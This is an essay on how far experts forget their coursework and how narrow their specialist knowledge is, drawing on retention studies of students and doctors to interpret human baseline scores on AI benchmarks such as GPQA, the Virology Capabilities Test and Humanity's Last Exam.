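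Barrantes and colleagues sorted the students by how much their main subject used mechanics. The 26 students whose subjects used it least had lost an estimated 61% of their rescaled score on the written problems, with a standard error of 10 points. At that rate, a student who scored 80 as a freshman would score about 31 as a senior. None of the 26 improved. The group included students of mathematics and civil engineering as well as literature and management, so some of them had presumably kept doing other kinds of calculations.

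Five of the nine students in physics, mechanical engineering and aeronautics did better than they had as freshmen, as did one of the 21 in a middle group that included economics, chemical engineering and computer science. The group of nine is very small. Students who choose physics probably liked mechanics from the start, but the study compares each student with their own earlier score, and that initial interest would not by itself have raised a score between 2005 and 2009.

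These results only partly support the suspicion that new physics graduates would do badly if they retook their old finals unprepared. Mechanics is the part of physics that later courses reuse most, so a graduate's memory of a second-year course that no later course built on could be much more like the MIT biologists' memory of mechanics.

The retest also had multiple-choice questions on more advanced ideas such as angular momentum and oscillation. The students' 2005 final had no questions of this kind, so the researchers compared the seniors with freshmen from later years. On the five questions for which they had figures, seniors averaged 32% and freshmen 65%. Seniors did worst on a question about a solid and a hollow cylinder rolling down a ramp. The solid one wins because less of its energy goes into spinning, which 11% of seniors and 61% of freshmen knew.

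If that question had five options, blind guessing would have given 20%. Many seniors must then have been drawn to a wrong answer, perhaps that the cylinders arrive together, as they would if they slid without friction. Correcting for guessing also makes the overall loss larger. If every question had five options, the chance-corrected scores would be 15% for seniors and 56% for freshmen, a loss of nearly three-quarters instead of half.

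On a third measure, the average score did not fall, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. The Mechanics Baseline Test is a standard set of 26 questions that most of the volunteers had also taken as freshmen. They averaged 17.1 at the end of the course and 17.6 as seniors, whatever their major. They had improved on nine questions and got worse on the other 17.

Barrantes and colleagues measured these changes as normalized gain, the share of the possible improvement that a student makes. A student who rises from 40% to 70% has a normalized gain of 50%. On the nine questions, the gain was 35% by the end of the course and 69% by graduation, both measured from the score on arrival at MIT. On the other 17, it was 29% by the end of the course and 16% by graduation. A separate estimate, based on each student's score at the end of the course, is that students lost 52% of what the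 course had taught them on those 17 questions. The results fit better with students losing part of what they learned in the course than with their losing a fixed share of everything they knew, including what they had learned at school.

The researchers grouped the questions after seeing which ones had improved scores. This exaggerates the contrast between the groups, because some scores will rise and others fall by chance. But six of the nine improved questions are about reading graphs of motion, and so many on one topic would be unlikely by chance. Students in any technical subject keep reading graphs, while few of them still calculate angular momentum.

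### Courses whose students forgot little

Other studies have found much smaller losses. McKee, Orlov and Owen (2025), in *As time goes by*, retested Cornell University students one to two and a half years after a course in introductory or intermediate microeconomics. Each course had its own test of about 30 multiple-choice questions, which the students had already taken at the end of the term. Introductory students lost 1 to 6 points in the first year, depending on when they had taken the course. Intermediate students lost 7 to 11 points in a year and a half.

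Pollock (2009), in *A Longitudinal Study of Student Conceptual Understanding in Electricity and Magnetism*, found a similarly small loss among physics majors at the University of Colorado. When they retook a test of basic concepts just before their third-year course on the subject, their scores had dropped 5 points over an average of 3.6 semesters. Wilcox, Pollock and Bolton (2020), in *Retention of conceptual learning after an interactive introductory physics course*, found no loss. They tested 1,068 Colorado students on forces and motion at the end of one physics course and again at the start of the next. On average, the students got about one more question right out of 47. Most had waited only one or three months, but the results were nearly the same for the 63 who had waited more than a year.

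| Course | Students | Time between tests | End of course | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory microeconomics, Cornell, 2019 | 84 | 1 year | 60% | 54% |
| Introductory microeconomics, Cornell, 2022 | 61 | 1 year | 58% | 57% |
| Intermediate microeconomics, Cornell, autumn 2019 | 53 | 1.5 years | 56% | 45% |
| Electromagnetism, Colorado | 38 | about 3.6 semesters | 61% | 56% |
| Advanced mechanics concepts, MIT | 56 | 7 semesters | 65% (other freshmen) | 32% |

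Part of the difference comes from the question format. The MIT students declined most on written problems, where they had to choose a method and carry it out without prompts. The Cornell and Colorado tests were multiple choice, so students may have recognized answers they couldn't have produced themselves.

Guessing also makes losses on such tests look smaller than they are. If each Cornell question had four options, correcting for guessing would change the drop from 60% to 54% into a drop from 47% to 39%. The students would then have lost 17% of what they knew, rather than the 10% implied by the raw scores. In the intermediate course, the drop from 56% to 45% would become a drop from 41% to 27%, a loss of about a third. The question format can't explain everything, however, because the MIT seniors also did badly on multiple-choice questions about rotation.

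Later use of the material explains more. Among the Cornell students retested after a year, 65% of the 2019 group had taken or were taking another course that used microeconomics, and the group as a whole lost 6 points. The share was 73% in the 2020 group, which lost 3 points, and 82% in the 2022 group, which lost 1 point. Three groups are too few to prove much, and one of them learned online during the pandemic. But comparisons between individual students also suggest that later use matters. Those enrolled in such a course at the time of the retest scored 0.30 standard deviations higher than otherwise similar students, though having finished one earlier made no clear difference.

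For the intermediate course, McKee and colleagues found no benefit from later courses, probably because few of them use the mathematical methods the test covers. Students who had held a job that used economics scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher at the first retest. Either the work kept their knowledge fresh or employers had picked the students who knew more.

The Colorado physics majors had also kept meeting the subject in laboratory courses, classical mechanics and modern physics. A study at Carnegie Mellon University suggests how much students forget without this exposure. In *A Tale of Two Curricula*, Kohlmyer, Caballero and colleagues (2009) gave the same electromagnetism test to 189 engineering and science students who, like those at MIT, did not know the test's subject beforehand. Some had finished the course 11 weeks earlier and others between 26 and 115 weeks earlier. The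 second group scored significantly lower, and Pollock puts the drop at roughly 20%. The groups were made up of different students, so they may have differed from the start. Each student had taken one of two versions of the course. One version produced much higher scores, but the rate of loss appeared to be the same after both.

Using a subject may keep knowledge of it from fading without adding to it. Pollock expected the third-year course in electromagnetism to improve students' grasp of the first-year concepts, but it did not. In an earlier group of 38 physics students, the average score was the same after the third-year course as at the end of the first-year one. Students starting a physics doctorate at Colorado averaged just over 80% on this test of first-year electromagnetism, far above the freshmen, but they still missed almost a fifth of the questions.

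The timing of the first test also affects how much people seem to forget. The MIT comparison starts from a final exam, for which students had revised. At Cornell, the end-of-term test earned only a little extra credit, and instructors presented it as a guide to what to study for the final. At Colorado, students took the test on forces and motion about a week before the final. The starting scores at Cornell and Colorado therefore leave out anything students crammed in the last few days before the final and later forgot.

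A low starting score also leaves less to lose. Physics majors at Colorado typically scored about 33% on the electromagnetism test before their first course. If the group that fell from 61% to 56% also started there, they gained about 28 points from the course and then lost 5 of them, or about 18%. That figure is fairer to compare with the 52% that MIT students lost on 17 questions of the Mechanics Baseline Test, and it is still much smaller. McKee and colleagues report no scores from before the introductory course, so the same calculation isn't possible for Cornell.

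Finally, students who take a retest are not always typical of their class. Between 25% and 46% of the introductory Cornell students took part in each retest, and the researchers recruited some of them by offering extra credit in other economics courses. At Colorado, only students who continued in physics could take the second test. Those who went on to the third-year electromagnetism course had averaged 68% at the end of the first-year course, compared with 55% for all first-year students. Only about 12% of the students invited to the MIT retest came, but their grades were typical and they did not know what they were volunteering for.

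People who take a test as physics experts stayed in the field, as the Colorado majors did. The small losses among those majors are probably the better guide to how much experts forget of the central material they kept using. If experts never needed a course again, their forgetting is probably closer to that of the MIT students who went into biology or management, though a PhD in the same field may make the course easier to reconstruct.

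### Forgotten, or never learned

Someone who answers a question wrong years after a course may have forgotten the answer, or may have got the same question wrong in the original exam. Csaba, Szabó and colleagues (2025), in *Variability in knowledge retention of medical students*, separated the two cases by repeating entire exams. They gave 41 students at the University of Pécs in Hungary the same physiology or microbiology exam they had passed about 16 weeks earlier, without telling them the subject in advance. The students had spent those weeks on holiday and on a practical placement, with no classes in either subject.

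The average in physiology fell from 70.4% to 53.5%. Following a method from 1964, the researchers then counted how often each student had been right both times, wrong both times, or right only once. Combining these counts with the two averages gives the complete picture for physiology:

| | Right on the retest | Wrong on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the exam | 44.5% | 25.9% |
| Wrong on the exam | 9.0% | 20.7% |

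Students missed 46.5% of the questions on the retest, but they had already missed almost half of those on the original exam. Csaba and colleagues describe these answers as "apparently never learned". The result for microbiology was nearly the same, with 20.2% of answers wrong both times. Anyone who saw only the retest and assumed the students had once known everything in the course would have estimated nearly twice as much forgetting as there was.

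Even the 25.9% in the upper right of the table probably overestimates forgetting. Students went from wrong to right on 9.0% of the questions without any teaching in between, most likely because they guessed correctly the second time. They must have guessed some answers correctly on the original exam too, and missing those questions the second time would look the same as forgetting.

Wilcox and colleagues also found changes in individual answers at Colorado, where the average stayed nearly constant. Students were right both times or wrong both times on 82.4% of answers. The other 17.6% changed, and almost as many went from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

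For this reason the usual measure, the retest score divided by the original score, can be misleading. The student at Pécs who kept the most by this measure, 97.2%, had the lowest score on the original microbiology exam and answered only 31.7% of the questions correctly both times. Across all 41 students, grades in other courses were moderately related to the share of questions answered correctly both times, but unrelated to the usual measure.

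The Pécs results come closer than the MIT ones to confirming the suspicion about unprepared graduates. Everyone in the study had passed the exam in early summer. By September, 9 of the 19 students in physiology and 15 of the 22 in microbiology scored below the pass mark. The groups were small, and the students were volunteers with nothing at stake on the retest, so some may not have tried as hard as they had the first time. Many had also only just passed the original exam, so a loss of about 15 points was enough to put more than half of the students below the pass mark.

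Even people who must have learned the material and cannot have forgotten it get some questions wrong. In one such question, a ball on a rigid rod swings down from a horizontal position, and the task is to say which way it is accelerating as it passes the lowest point. It is accelerating straight up towards the pivot, because acceleration is any change in velocity, including a change of direction, and a ball moving in a circle is always changing direction. A tempting wrong answer is that it has no acceleration, because it is no longer speeding up and hasn't yet begun to slow down.

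The ball's acceleration is easy to calculate. If the rod has length *R*, the ball has fallen a distance *R*, so conservation of energy gives *v*² = 2*gR*, where *g* is the acceleration of a freely falling object. Motion in a circle requires an acceleration of *v*²/*R*, so the answer is 2*g*, although zero is tempting.

The University of Maryland's *Teaching Physics with the Physics Suite* warns instructors that even physics graduate students have difficulty with the acceleration at the bottom of a swing, because they tend to see the motion there as straight. *Centripetal Acceleration* (2016) describes a survey by Reif and colleagues of several Berkeley physics professors who had recently taught introductory physics. A surprisingly large fraction made the same mistake and said that the acceleration at the lowest point was zero. When the researchers asked them to think again, about half noticed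 the mistake and the other half repeated it.

These professors probably knew the formula for circular motion, which they had just been teaching, but didn't see that it applied. That is more likely than that they had forgotten it or never learned it. Results with a similar problem support this. In *Using Isomorphic Problems to Learn Introductory Physics* (2016), 21 of 26 graduate students solved a problem about a tire swing that depends on the same acceleration. Those who failed mostly treated the swing as if it were hanging at rest. So a graduate student can get one question about circular motion right and another wrong, and the result depends on which question the test includes.

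An evaluator running a benchmark asks each question once and records whether the answer is right. To find out why an expert got a question wrong, the evaluator would have to ask it again with a hint, as Reif and colleagues did, or let the expert study the topic briefly and measure the time saved in relearning it, as Ebbinghaus did. A professor who overlooked something may need only a few seconds to correct the answer, and someone who has forgotten a course should relearn it faster than a beginner would learn it.

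## What working professionals forget, and how fast it comes back

Most baseliners are tested years after leaving university, and have used only part of what they learned there since. Doctors are the best-studied example. They all learn basic sciences such as anatomy, biochemistry and physiology, then take jobs that use some of this knowledge every day and some of it almost never.

### Dutch doctors, decades after medical school

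Custers and ten Cate (2011), in *Very long-term retention of basic science knowledge in doctors after graduation*, tested 149 medical students and doctors in the Netherlands on four basic sciences. Students got about 40% of the questions right, while doctors with many years of practice got 25% to 30%. Albert et al. (2024), who reviewed ten studies of how well doctors retain basic science, add that doctors who had graduated more than 50 years earlier still averaged 25%.

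The students missed 60% of the questions. The experienced doctors missed at least 70%, scoring between five-eighths and three-quarters as high as the students. Custers and ten Cate conclude that their results do not support the popular notion that doctors forget most basic science soon after graduating. The doctors' scores could easily give that impression without the students' scores for comparison. The students were in their fifth or sixth year, so presumably some had forgotten material from the first years and some had never learned it.

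These scores combine knowledge that doctors use with knowledge they don't. When the researchers accounted for rehearsal, they found that doctors forgot little in the first 1.5 to 2 years after last using a piece of knowledge. After that, forgetting followed a logarithmic curve, and 15% to 20% remained after 25 years or more. The loss starts later than in most studies of students, perhaps because the researchers measured time from the last use rather than from a final exam that students had crammed for.

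Suppose a doctor could answer 40% of the questions on a topic two years after last using it, and 17.5% after 25 years. A logarithmic curve through these two scores drops by about 6 percentage points each time the interval doubles, to 34% after four years, 28% after eight and 21% after sixteen. Because the losses become so gradual, evaluators would learn more about what a baseliner still remembers by asking what she works on than when she graduated.

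Scores this low are hard to interpret without knowing the guessing rate. Albert et al. describe the Dutch test as multiple choice. With four options, the oldest doctors' 25% would be no better than guessing, and scores of 15% to 20% would be worse. The questions probably had more options, or the researchers corrected for guessing.

A more serious problem is that the study compared different people. Doctors who graduated 50 years apart had different teachers and textbooks, and the older ones may never have learned some of what the test covered. *Age and cognitive skills* (Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a single round of tests, Germans' average literacy scores fell steadily from age 20. But when testers returned to 3,263 of the same adults 3.5 years later, the changes in their scores implied that literacy rises until about age 46, and numeracy until about 41. The older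 Germans had scored lower partly because of differences between generations. If the same is true of Dutch doctors, they have forgotten less than their scores suggest.

Medical knowledge also goes out of date. In *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, Caddick, Fraundorf and colleagues (2023) cite a review in which 45 of 62 studies found that older or longer-practising doctors did worse on at least some measures. They warn that age is confounded with time since training, changes in medical standards, experience with patients and narrowing specialization. An old study of an American internal medicine exam separated out the effect of changing standards. Older doctors did worse on questions about standards that had changed in the previous 30 years, but no worse on the rest. Some of them may have correctly remembered what they had learned but answered wrongly because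 it was out of date.

### Which subjects doctors keep

Albert et al. report average scores ranging from 45% to 83% in anatomy, about 45% in biochemistry and pharmacology, and 39% in microbiology. They infer that doctors retain anatomy best and microbiology worst. But the scores come from different tests taken by different people, so the microbiology test may have been harder, and most of the studies have no record of what those people knew as students.

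The ranking of subjects was quite different when doctors took a single test on several of them. Alele, Albert and colleagues (2024), in *The perceived relevance, utility and retention of basic sciences in general practice*, gave 30 questions to 61 Australian doctors training as general practitioners, typically five years after graduation. The doctors averaged 75% in biochemistry and 56% in anatomy. Each subject had five questions, so one question that nobody could answer would have lowered the group's average in that subject by 20 percentage points. Neither ranking is a good guide to which subjects doctors forget.

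There is better evidence that using knowledge helps people keep it. Gupta and colleagues (2008), whose study Albert et al. summarize, tested 128 British doctors on anatomy. Newly qualified doctors averaged 72%, those two to four years past graduation averaged 77%, and trainees with at least four years' experience averaged 82%. Ten doctors who taught anatomy scored 83%. Practice and teaching probably improved the doctors' knowledge, although those who were good at anatomy may also have been more likely to choose work that required it.

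*Retention of skull anatomy knowledge in dental education* reports a milder version of this pattern. Fifth-year dental students retested without warning 2.5 years after the original exam had kept less than half of their knowledge of the skull. Postgraduates had learned the material much earlier but did about as well. So people who keep using basic material can know it as well as recent students do, or better.

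### Knowledge folded into practice

A doctor may also forget the details of a subject but still benefit from having learned it. Psychologists call this encapsulated knowledge. As Csaba and colleagues explain the theory, doctors absorb basic science into their knowledge of diseases and patients, then usually rely on that knowledge to make a diagnosis rather than applying the science directly.

Caddick and colleagues give the example of a thin, trembling, sweating patient with bulging eyes and a swollen neck. A student might have to work out the cause from what thyroid hormone does in the body. An experienced doctor thinks of an overactive thyroid as soon as the patient walks in. The physiology once helped her make sense of these signs, but she no longer has to reason through it. She could fail a biochemistry question about the hormone and still treat the patient well.

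People may use such knowledge without noticing. In another study from the review by Albert et al., Vorstenbosch and colleagues (2016) asked ten junior doctors in the Netherlands to recall what they had been thinking during consultations. All ten reported picturing the anatomy they needed, but about half had not been aware of doing so until the researchers asked. Basic science also seems to help people remember clinical facts. Students who learned why a disease causes its symptoms were later better at diagnosing it than students who had learned only how often the symptoms occur.

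Written tests are still relevant to patient care. Alele and colleagues found that the Australian trainees with higher scores in basic science also tended to score higher on a clinical exam, with a correlation of 0.47. Caddick and colleagues describe a study in which doctors with lower scores on an American recertification exam were also less likely to order recommended tests for patients with diabetes or heart disease. That exam covers clinical medicine and not biochemistry, so the result is compatible with encapsulation, but it makes a doctor's poor score on clinical questions harder to excuse.

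The type of question therefore affects what a medical baseline can show. If a model beats experienced doctors on isolated biochemistry facts, it can supply more of those facts than the doctors can recall. Finding out whether it is also better at diagnosis requires a test with cases like the ones doctors see.

### Refresher courses and relearning

Doctors can relearn in a few hours much of what they have forgotten. Chino and colleagues (2011) tested the anatomy knowledge of ten residents training to treat cancer with radiation, who need to know which organs lie near a tumour. Their median score was 59% before a one-hour lecture and an hour with dissected bodies, and 86% on a test one to three months afterward.

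Albert et al. include two other refresher studies. Labranche and colleagues (2014) taught anatomy to a similar group of 17 people. Kleiman and colleagues (2017) randomly divided 30 anaesthesiology residents and medical students into two groups, one of which practised producing the material from memory (generative retrieval).

| Study | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chino and colleagues | 10 | 59% | 86% after 1–3 months |
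| Labranche and colleagues, chest | 17 | 45% | 85% |
| Labranche and colleagues, abdomen | 17 | 60% | 70% |
| Labranche and colleagues, male pelvis | 17 | 50% | 80% |
| Kleiman and colleagues, retrieval group | 30 in both groups | 49% | 90% after a week, 83% after a month |
| Kleiman and colleagues, control group | 30 in both groups | 50% | 82% after a week, 72% after a month |

These are small studies, and the first two had no control group, so some of the improvement may come from having seen a similar test before. The gains also began to fade quickly. Between the first week and the end of the month, Kleiman's control group lost 10 of the 32 points it had gained, and the retrieval group lost 7 of 41.

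It is tempting to conclude that the residents improved so much because they had learned the anatomy before. That is likely, but these studies don't show it, because nobody gave the same lessons to people who had never studied anatomy. The proper measure is the one Ebbinghaus used:

savings = (time to learn − time to relearn) / time to learn

Caddick and colleagues summarize research showing that people relearn material faster than they first learned it. If a topic took someone 20 hours to learn as a student and takes 5 hours to relearn, the savings in time are 75%. Caddick and colleagues explain that much forgotten knowledge is still in memory and has only become hard to retrieve. A word on the tip of the tongue often comes back later without any study, and a hint can bring back a fact that someone couldn't recall alone.

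In two extreme cases, some benefit of practice lasted for decades. *Two case studies of very long-term retention* (Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of two of its authors. Richard Atkinson had memorized sequences of adjectives for his doctoral experiments in 1954. After 67 years, he studied lists in which some of these words were in their original order and others were scrambled. Over repeated attempts, he correctly anticipated an average of 2.9 words in the original order and 1.6 in the scrambled order, although he did not recognize any of the words as coming from his dissertation. Denis Cousineau had spent 74 hour-long sessions in the late 1990s on visual search, much of it looking for particular unfamiliar shapes. When he tried again 22 years later, he was about as fast as in his twelfth session of that task.

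Each case involves only one person, and Maxcey and colleagues call the 67-year result only suggestive. But Atkinson would have appeared to remember nothing on any ordinary test, so his case shows why a failed test question is weak evidence that someone has completely lost a piece of knowledge.

A low score from an unprepared expert can have very different practical consequences. Suppose two physicists miss the same question on optics. One took the course 15 years ago and has not needed it since, and the other never took it. If optics came up at work, the first could probably refresh her memory in an afternoon, while the second might need weeks to learn it. A model that outscores both has beaten what they can do on the day of the test, but the first physicist could do much better after a little reading.

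### Skills without use outside medicine

Psychologists have studied the loss of unused skills in many other settings, though seldom in people with years of professional training. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 178 results from earlier studies. They measured each loss as an effect size:

*d* = (average on the retest − average right after training) / standard deviation

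A value of −1 means the average fell by one standard deviation. The average loss was 0.75 standard deviations for physical tasks and 1.15 for cognitive tasks, such as problem solving and decision making. If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of 1.15 brings the average person down to a score that about an eighth of the group fell below right after training.

These numbers are a poor guide to what an expert forgets. Laboratory studies supplied 88% of the original results, and about half of the combined ones came from intervals of a week or less. Only three of the combined results covered more than a year, and their average loss was 1.27 standard deviations. People tested after one to three months had also lost less than people tested within a week, most likely because the studies used different tasks. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a later analysis,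 supports Arthur and colleagues' conclusion that people lose more when a task is more mentally demanding.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) has far more data, from 457 reports, but covers only skills with a physical component. After about 6.5 months without using such a skill, people had lost half of the accuracy they gained in training, and after about 13 months, half of the speed. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) cites research in which simple refresher exercises often weren't enough to restore skill at military tasks, such as operating the gunner's position in a tank. It also cites a study in which only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after being certified.

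The German data are more relevant to mental skills that people practise at work. Hanushek and colleagues grouped workers by how often they read or did mathematics at work and at home, such as reading memos or calculating budgets. Workers with above-average use showed no decline on average up to age 65, the oldest age in the data. The other workers' scores began to fall in their mid-thirties.

The difference appeared only after the researchers corrected for luck in the first test. People with unusually high scores tend to do slightly worse the next time, and frequent users had high scores on average, so the uncorrected data made them seem to lose numeracy after 40. Even the corrected results do not prove that use preserves skill, because people whose arithmetic is getting worse may avoid jobs that require it. Reading and arithmetic are much more general than the knowledge an expert benchmark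 tests. But the pattern agrees with the results for British doctors and anatomy.

Practising lawyers and engineers would be good groups to study next, since many of them passed a broad licensing exam and then specialized. There seems to be no comparable body of research on how they would do if they retook those exams without preparing. Judging by the research on doctors, a tax lawyer would probably still do well on tax and much worse on criminal procedure, but this is a guess, and the size of the difference is unknown.

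### Why experts misjudge what they and their colleagues know

People who have forgotten part of their own subject often fail to realize it. Fisher and Keil (2016), in *The Curse of Expertise*, asked people how well they could explain various topics and then had them explain those topics in full. People with more education judged themselves accurately on topics that were merely familiar, but they overestimated how well they understood topics from their college major and were surprised when they tried to explain them.

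Fisher and Keil attribute this to people not noticing what they have forgotten. A chemistry graduate may feel sure she can explain how a battery works because she remembers being able to. She finds that she has forgotten the details only when she gets to the electrodes. Someone who never studied chemistry has no such memory, so he would not be misled in this way.

Knowing an answer also distorts people's estimates of what others know. In *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, Tullis and Feder (2022) had 131 students go through the same 40 trivia questions three times. Each time, the students answered the questions, saw the correct answers, and estimated how many other students would know each one without studying. Their own scores rose from 43% to 88%, and their average estimate for other students rose from 53% to 57%. The true figure was 44%, so the overestimate grew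 from 9 points to about 12. They also became slightly worse at telling which questions other people would find hard.

This last result suggests why the problem is hard to fix. Before studying, a student who struggles with a question has a clue that others will struggle too. Once she knows all the answers, every question feels easy and she no longer has that clue. In further experiments, Tullis and Feder got people to rely less on their own knowledge, but their estimates did not improve. In earlier research, warnings and rewards did not remove the bias either.

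Experts who write benchmark questions are in a similar position. They have the answer in front of them and may overestimate how much they remember of the surrounding course, so they will probably expect too many of their colleagues to get the question right. If so, popular expectations of what someone with a PhD "should" be able to answer are too high, and measured human baselines will often look disappointing by comparison. But neither experiment asked trained people to predict the scores of others in their profession, so we can't infer from the 12-point error with trivia how large the error would be in physics or law.

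People can also underestimate how widely an answer is known when they don't know it themselves. A neurologist who can no longer name a certain nerve may assume that most neurologists have forgotten it, although some of her colleagues use the name every week. Experiences like hers may partly explain the suspicion that experts have forgotten most of what they learned as undergraduates.

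## How far an expert's knowledge reaches outside the specialty

Experts miss questions in their own discipline partly because they forget material and partly because nobody learns all of it. A physics student takes courses in mechanics, electromagnetism, quantum theory and statistical physics, then spends her doctorate on a topic such as the magnetism of one family of crystals. She ends up knowing that topic far better than any course would have taught it. Her later reading and experiments mostly stay close to it, so she rarely uses the rest of physics. If her memory works like that of the Dutch doctors, she will forget little of the unused material in the first two years but much of it over the next twenty.

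A scientist with a PhD who works on crystals may have last studied optics at 21 and never taken a course in organic synthesis or immunology. She would have to learn those last two fields from scratch, not relearn them. An evaluator who recruits her as a scientist with a PhD could give her questions on crystals, optics and the immune system, and her score will depend heavily on how many questions come from each field.

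### PhDs inside and outside their own fields

The best-known measurement of this difference comes from GPQA, which tested two groups with the same level of training. According to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, the experts had or were pursuing PhDs in the question's field, while the non-experts had or were pursuing PhDs in other fields. The non-experts had an incentive to do well and could search the web.

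According to results quoted in an article on From the New World, the experts got 65% right, while the non-experts, who were equally trained and had a search engine, got 34%. Correcting for guessing lowers these scores to 53% and 12%. By that estimate, the experts knew more than four times as many of the answers as the non-experts.

The gap between experts and outsiders would probably be smaller on an ordinary exam. GPQA was designed to have questions that a capable outsider could not answer by searching, so low scores from outsiders were partly the goal. The article argues that GPQA is therefore a test of "highly specific domain expertise", and that companies such as Anthropic are wrong to present it as a test of reasoning. The first claim is reasonable, but the second doesn't follow from it. A physicist who reasons well may fail a chemistry question because she lacks the facts, but a chemist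 who has the facts still needs to reason with them and can slip. Many of the experts' errors were slips of this kind on difficult questions, and conservatively discounting them raises the experts' accuracy from 65% to 74%.

A PhD field is also very broad. A commenter on the article with a PhD in organic chemistry suspected that most organic chemists could not have answered a particular question in their field without writing out all the structures, and perhaps not even then.

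The 65% average could therefore hide large differences within a field. Someone who gets 65% on every topic has the same average as someone who gets 95% on the quarter of the questions nearest her research and 55% on the rest. The suspicion that physicists know distant parts of physics at about undergraduate level is about scores like the 55% in this invented example. GPQA's published averages can't be used to test it, because they compare whole disciplines.

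### Specialists tested on their own subjects

Evaluators can try to avoid the problem by giving people only questions from their specialties. *SciPredict* did this for 405 questions about the results of experiments published after March 2025, divided among 33 subfields of physics, chemistry and biology. The baseliners had not written the questions, and three-quarters of them had doctorates. They averaged about 20%, with 26% in physics, 23% in biology and 9% in chemistry. Fifteen models, the newest from late 2025, scored between 14% and 26% without web access.

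The questions seem to have been matched to people's specialties more loosely than the paper suggests. It says the questions fell within each person's area of active research, but its list of baseliners' specialties includes zoology under both optics and particle physics, and software engineering under immunology. Some of these people may have had a second field that the list doesn't connect to them. The paper's percentages fit a group of 39, which would have included seven physicists to cover nine subfields of physics.

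Better matching might not have helped much, because even specialists don't know the result of an experiment they haven't heard of. The chemists might have scored as well by guessing. Multiple-choice questions with three or four options made up 40% of the test. If each had one right option and they made up the same share of the chemistry questions, someone who guessed on them and got everything else wrong would score between 10% and 13%. *SciPredict* is therefore weak evidence about how much specialists know of their subjects, though it does show that "expert level" on a test can be a very low score.

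The Virology Capabilities Test is closer to the knowledge specialists use at work, covering laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience, of which 322 remained after review, editing and trials with non-experts. Virologists then answered sets of questions tailored to their self-reported areas of expertise.

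The virologists averaged 22.1%, according to the newsletter issue *AISN 52 an expert virology benchmark*. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model that the company has long since surpassed, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions chosen for them. Trouble interpreting images doesn't explain the low human score. About two-thirds of the questions include an image, but experts scored 21.1% on the questions without one, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

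More likely, each question came out of someone's particular experience. Two virologists can specialize in growing the same virus, but only one may have seen the cells die in the way a question describes. The virologists also chose their own areas. Fisher and Keil found that people with more education tend to overestimate what they still understand of their college major, so some of the virologists may have listed methods they hadn't used for years.

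o3 outscored the virologists on subjects they had picked for themselves, which makes its result more convincing. If the questions had covered all of virology, broad but shallow knowledge might have explained its higher score.

### How coverage changes an expert's score

When evaluators don't match questions to people, a baseliner's score depends on how much of the test falls within her specialty:

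expected score = *f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × *b*

Here *f* is the share of questions in the expert's specialty, *a* is her accuracy on those questions, and *b* is her accuracy on the others. Suppose a quarter of the questions are in her specialty, and she gets 80% of those right and 40% of the rest. Her expected score is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 20% + 30% = 50%.

The table shows the effect of changing the share. The last column uses the accuracies of GPQA's two groups, 65% and 34%, instead of the invented ones.

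| Share of questions in the specialty | Score with 80% inside and 40% outside | Score with 65% inside and 34% outside |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 34% |
| 10% | 44% | 37% |
| 25% | 50% | 42% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 70% | 57% |
| 100% | 80% | 65% |

In the middle column, people with identical knowledge score from 50% to 80% as the share of questions in their specialty rises from 25% to 100%. An evaluator could truthfully call them experts in every case. The choice of questions alone produces this 30-point range, with no difference in talent, effort or memory. The range is wider on GPQA Diamond, where non-experts scored 21.9% and experts scored 81.2% or 69.7%, depending on who recruited them.

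A model that gets 60% on every topic would beat the person whose specialty covers a quarter of the test by 10 points, and lose by 10 points to the person whose specialty covers three-quarters. Both people get 80% inside their specialties, so the model does worse than either of them there. A model can therefore outscore an expert on the whole test and still score lower than she does on her own subject.

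An expert's accuracy declines gradually outside the specialty rather than dropping from 80% to 40% at its boundary. A specialist in magnetism presumably knows more about superconductors than about galaxies. The formula can account for this with a term for each topic, equal to the topic's share of the questions times the person's accuracy on it. For example, someone might get 80% on the tenth of the test that she works on, 60% on the three-tenths that is closely related, and 40% on the remaining six-tenths. Her total is 8% + 18% + 24%, which is again 50%.

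Two people can get the same total score even if one's knowledge declines faster with distance from her specialty, so an evaluator can't tell the rate of decline from a single score. She could measure it with little extra work by having baseliners mark each question's topic as one they work on, one they once studied or one they never studied, and reporting a score for each category. The second and third scores would help separate what people had forgotten from what they had never learned, which GPQA's comparison of two groups doesn't do.

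### An exam too broad for any one person

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the extreme case. Its 2,500 questions cover more than a hundred subjects and come from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. One question is about how many tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another requires finding the closed syllables in a verse of the Hebrew Psalms according to recent research on medieval pronunciation. The subjects also include classical ballet, chess and chemical engineering. There is no particular reason to expect someone who can answer the hummingbird question to be able to answer any of the others.

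Neither the paper nor the version published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), gives a score for people, although both refer to a gap between models and the "expert human frontier". The phrase seems to mean that at least one person, usually the contributor, knew the answer to each question. Students from leading American universities worked through a sample of the questions to find errors, but Phan and colleagues don't report how many the students got right.

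Some publications nevertheless report a human score. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) states that experts score around 90% in their own domains, and *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning by AI, puts their average accuracy above 90%. Neither describes testing anyone. A score that high would also be surprising, given that expert reviewers disagreed with an estimated 15.4% of the official answers.

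The formula gives a rough idea of what one person might score. *Nature*'s version puts mathematics at 41% of the questions, chemistry at 7% and engineering at 4%. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, with five or more options, so blind guessing would earn at most about 5% overall. Now make the generous assumption that a specialist gets 80% of the questions in her whole discipline and only guesses on the rest:

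| Specialist | Calculation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | 0.41 × 80% + 0.59 × 5% | 36% |
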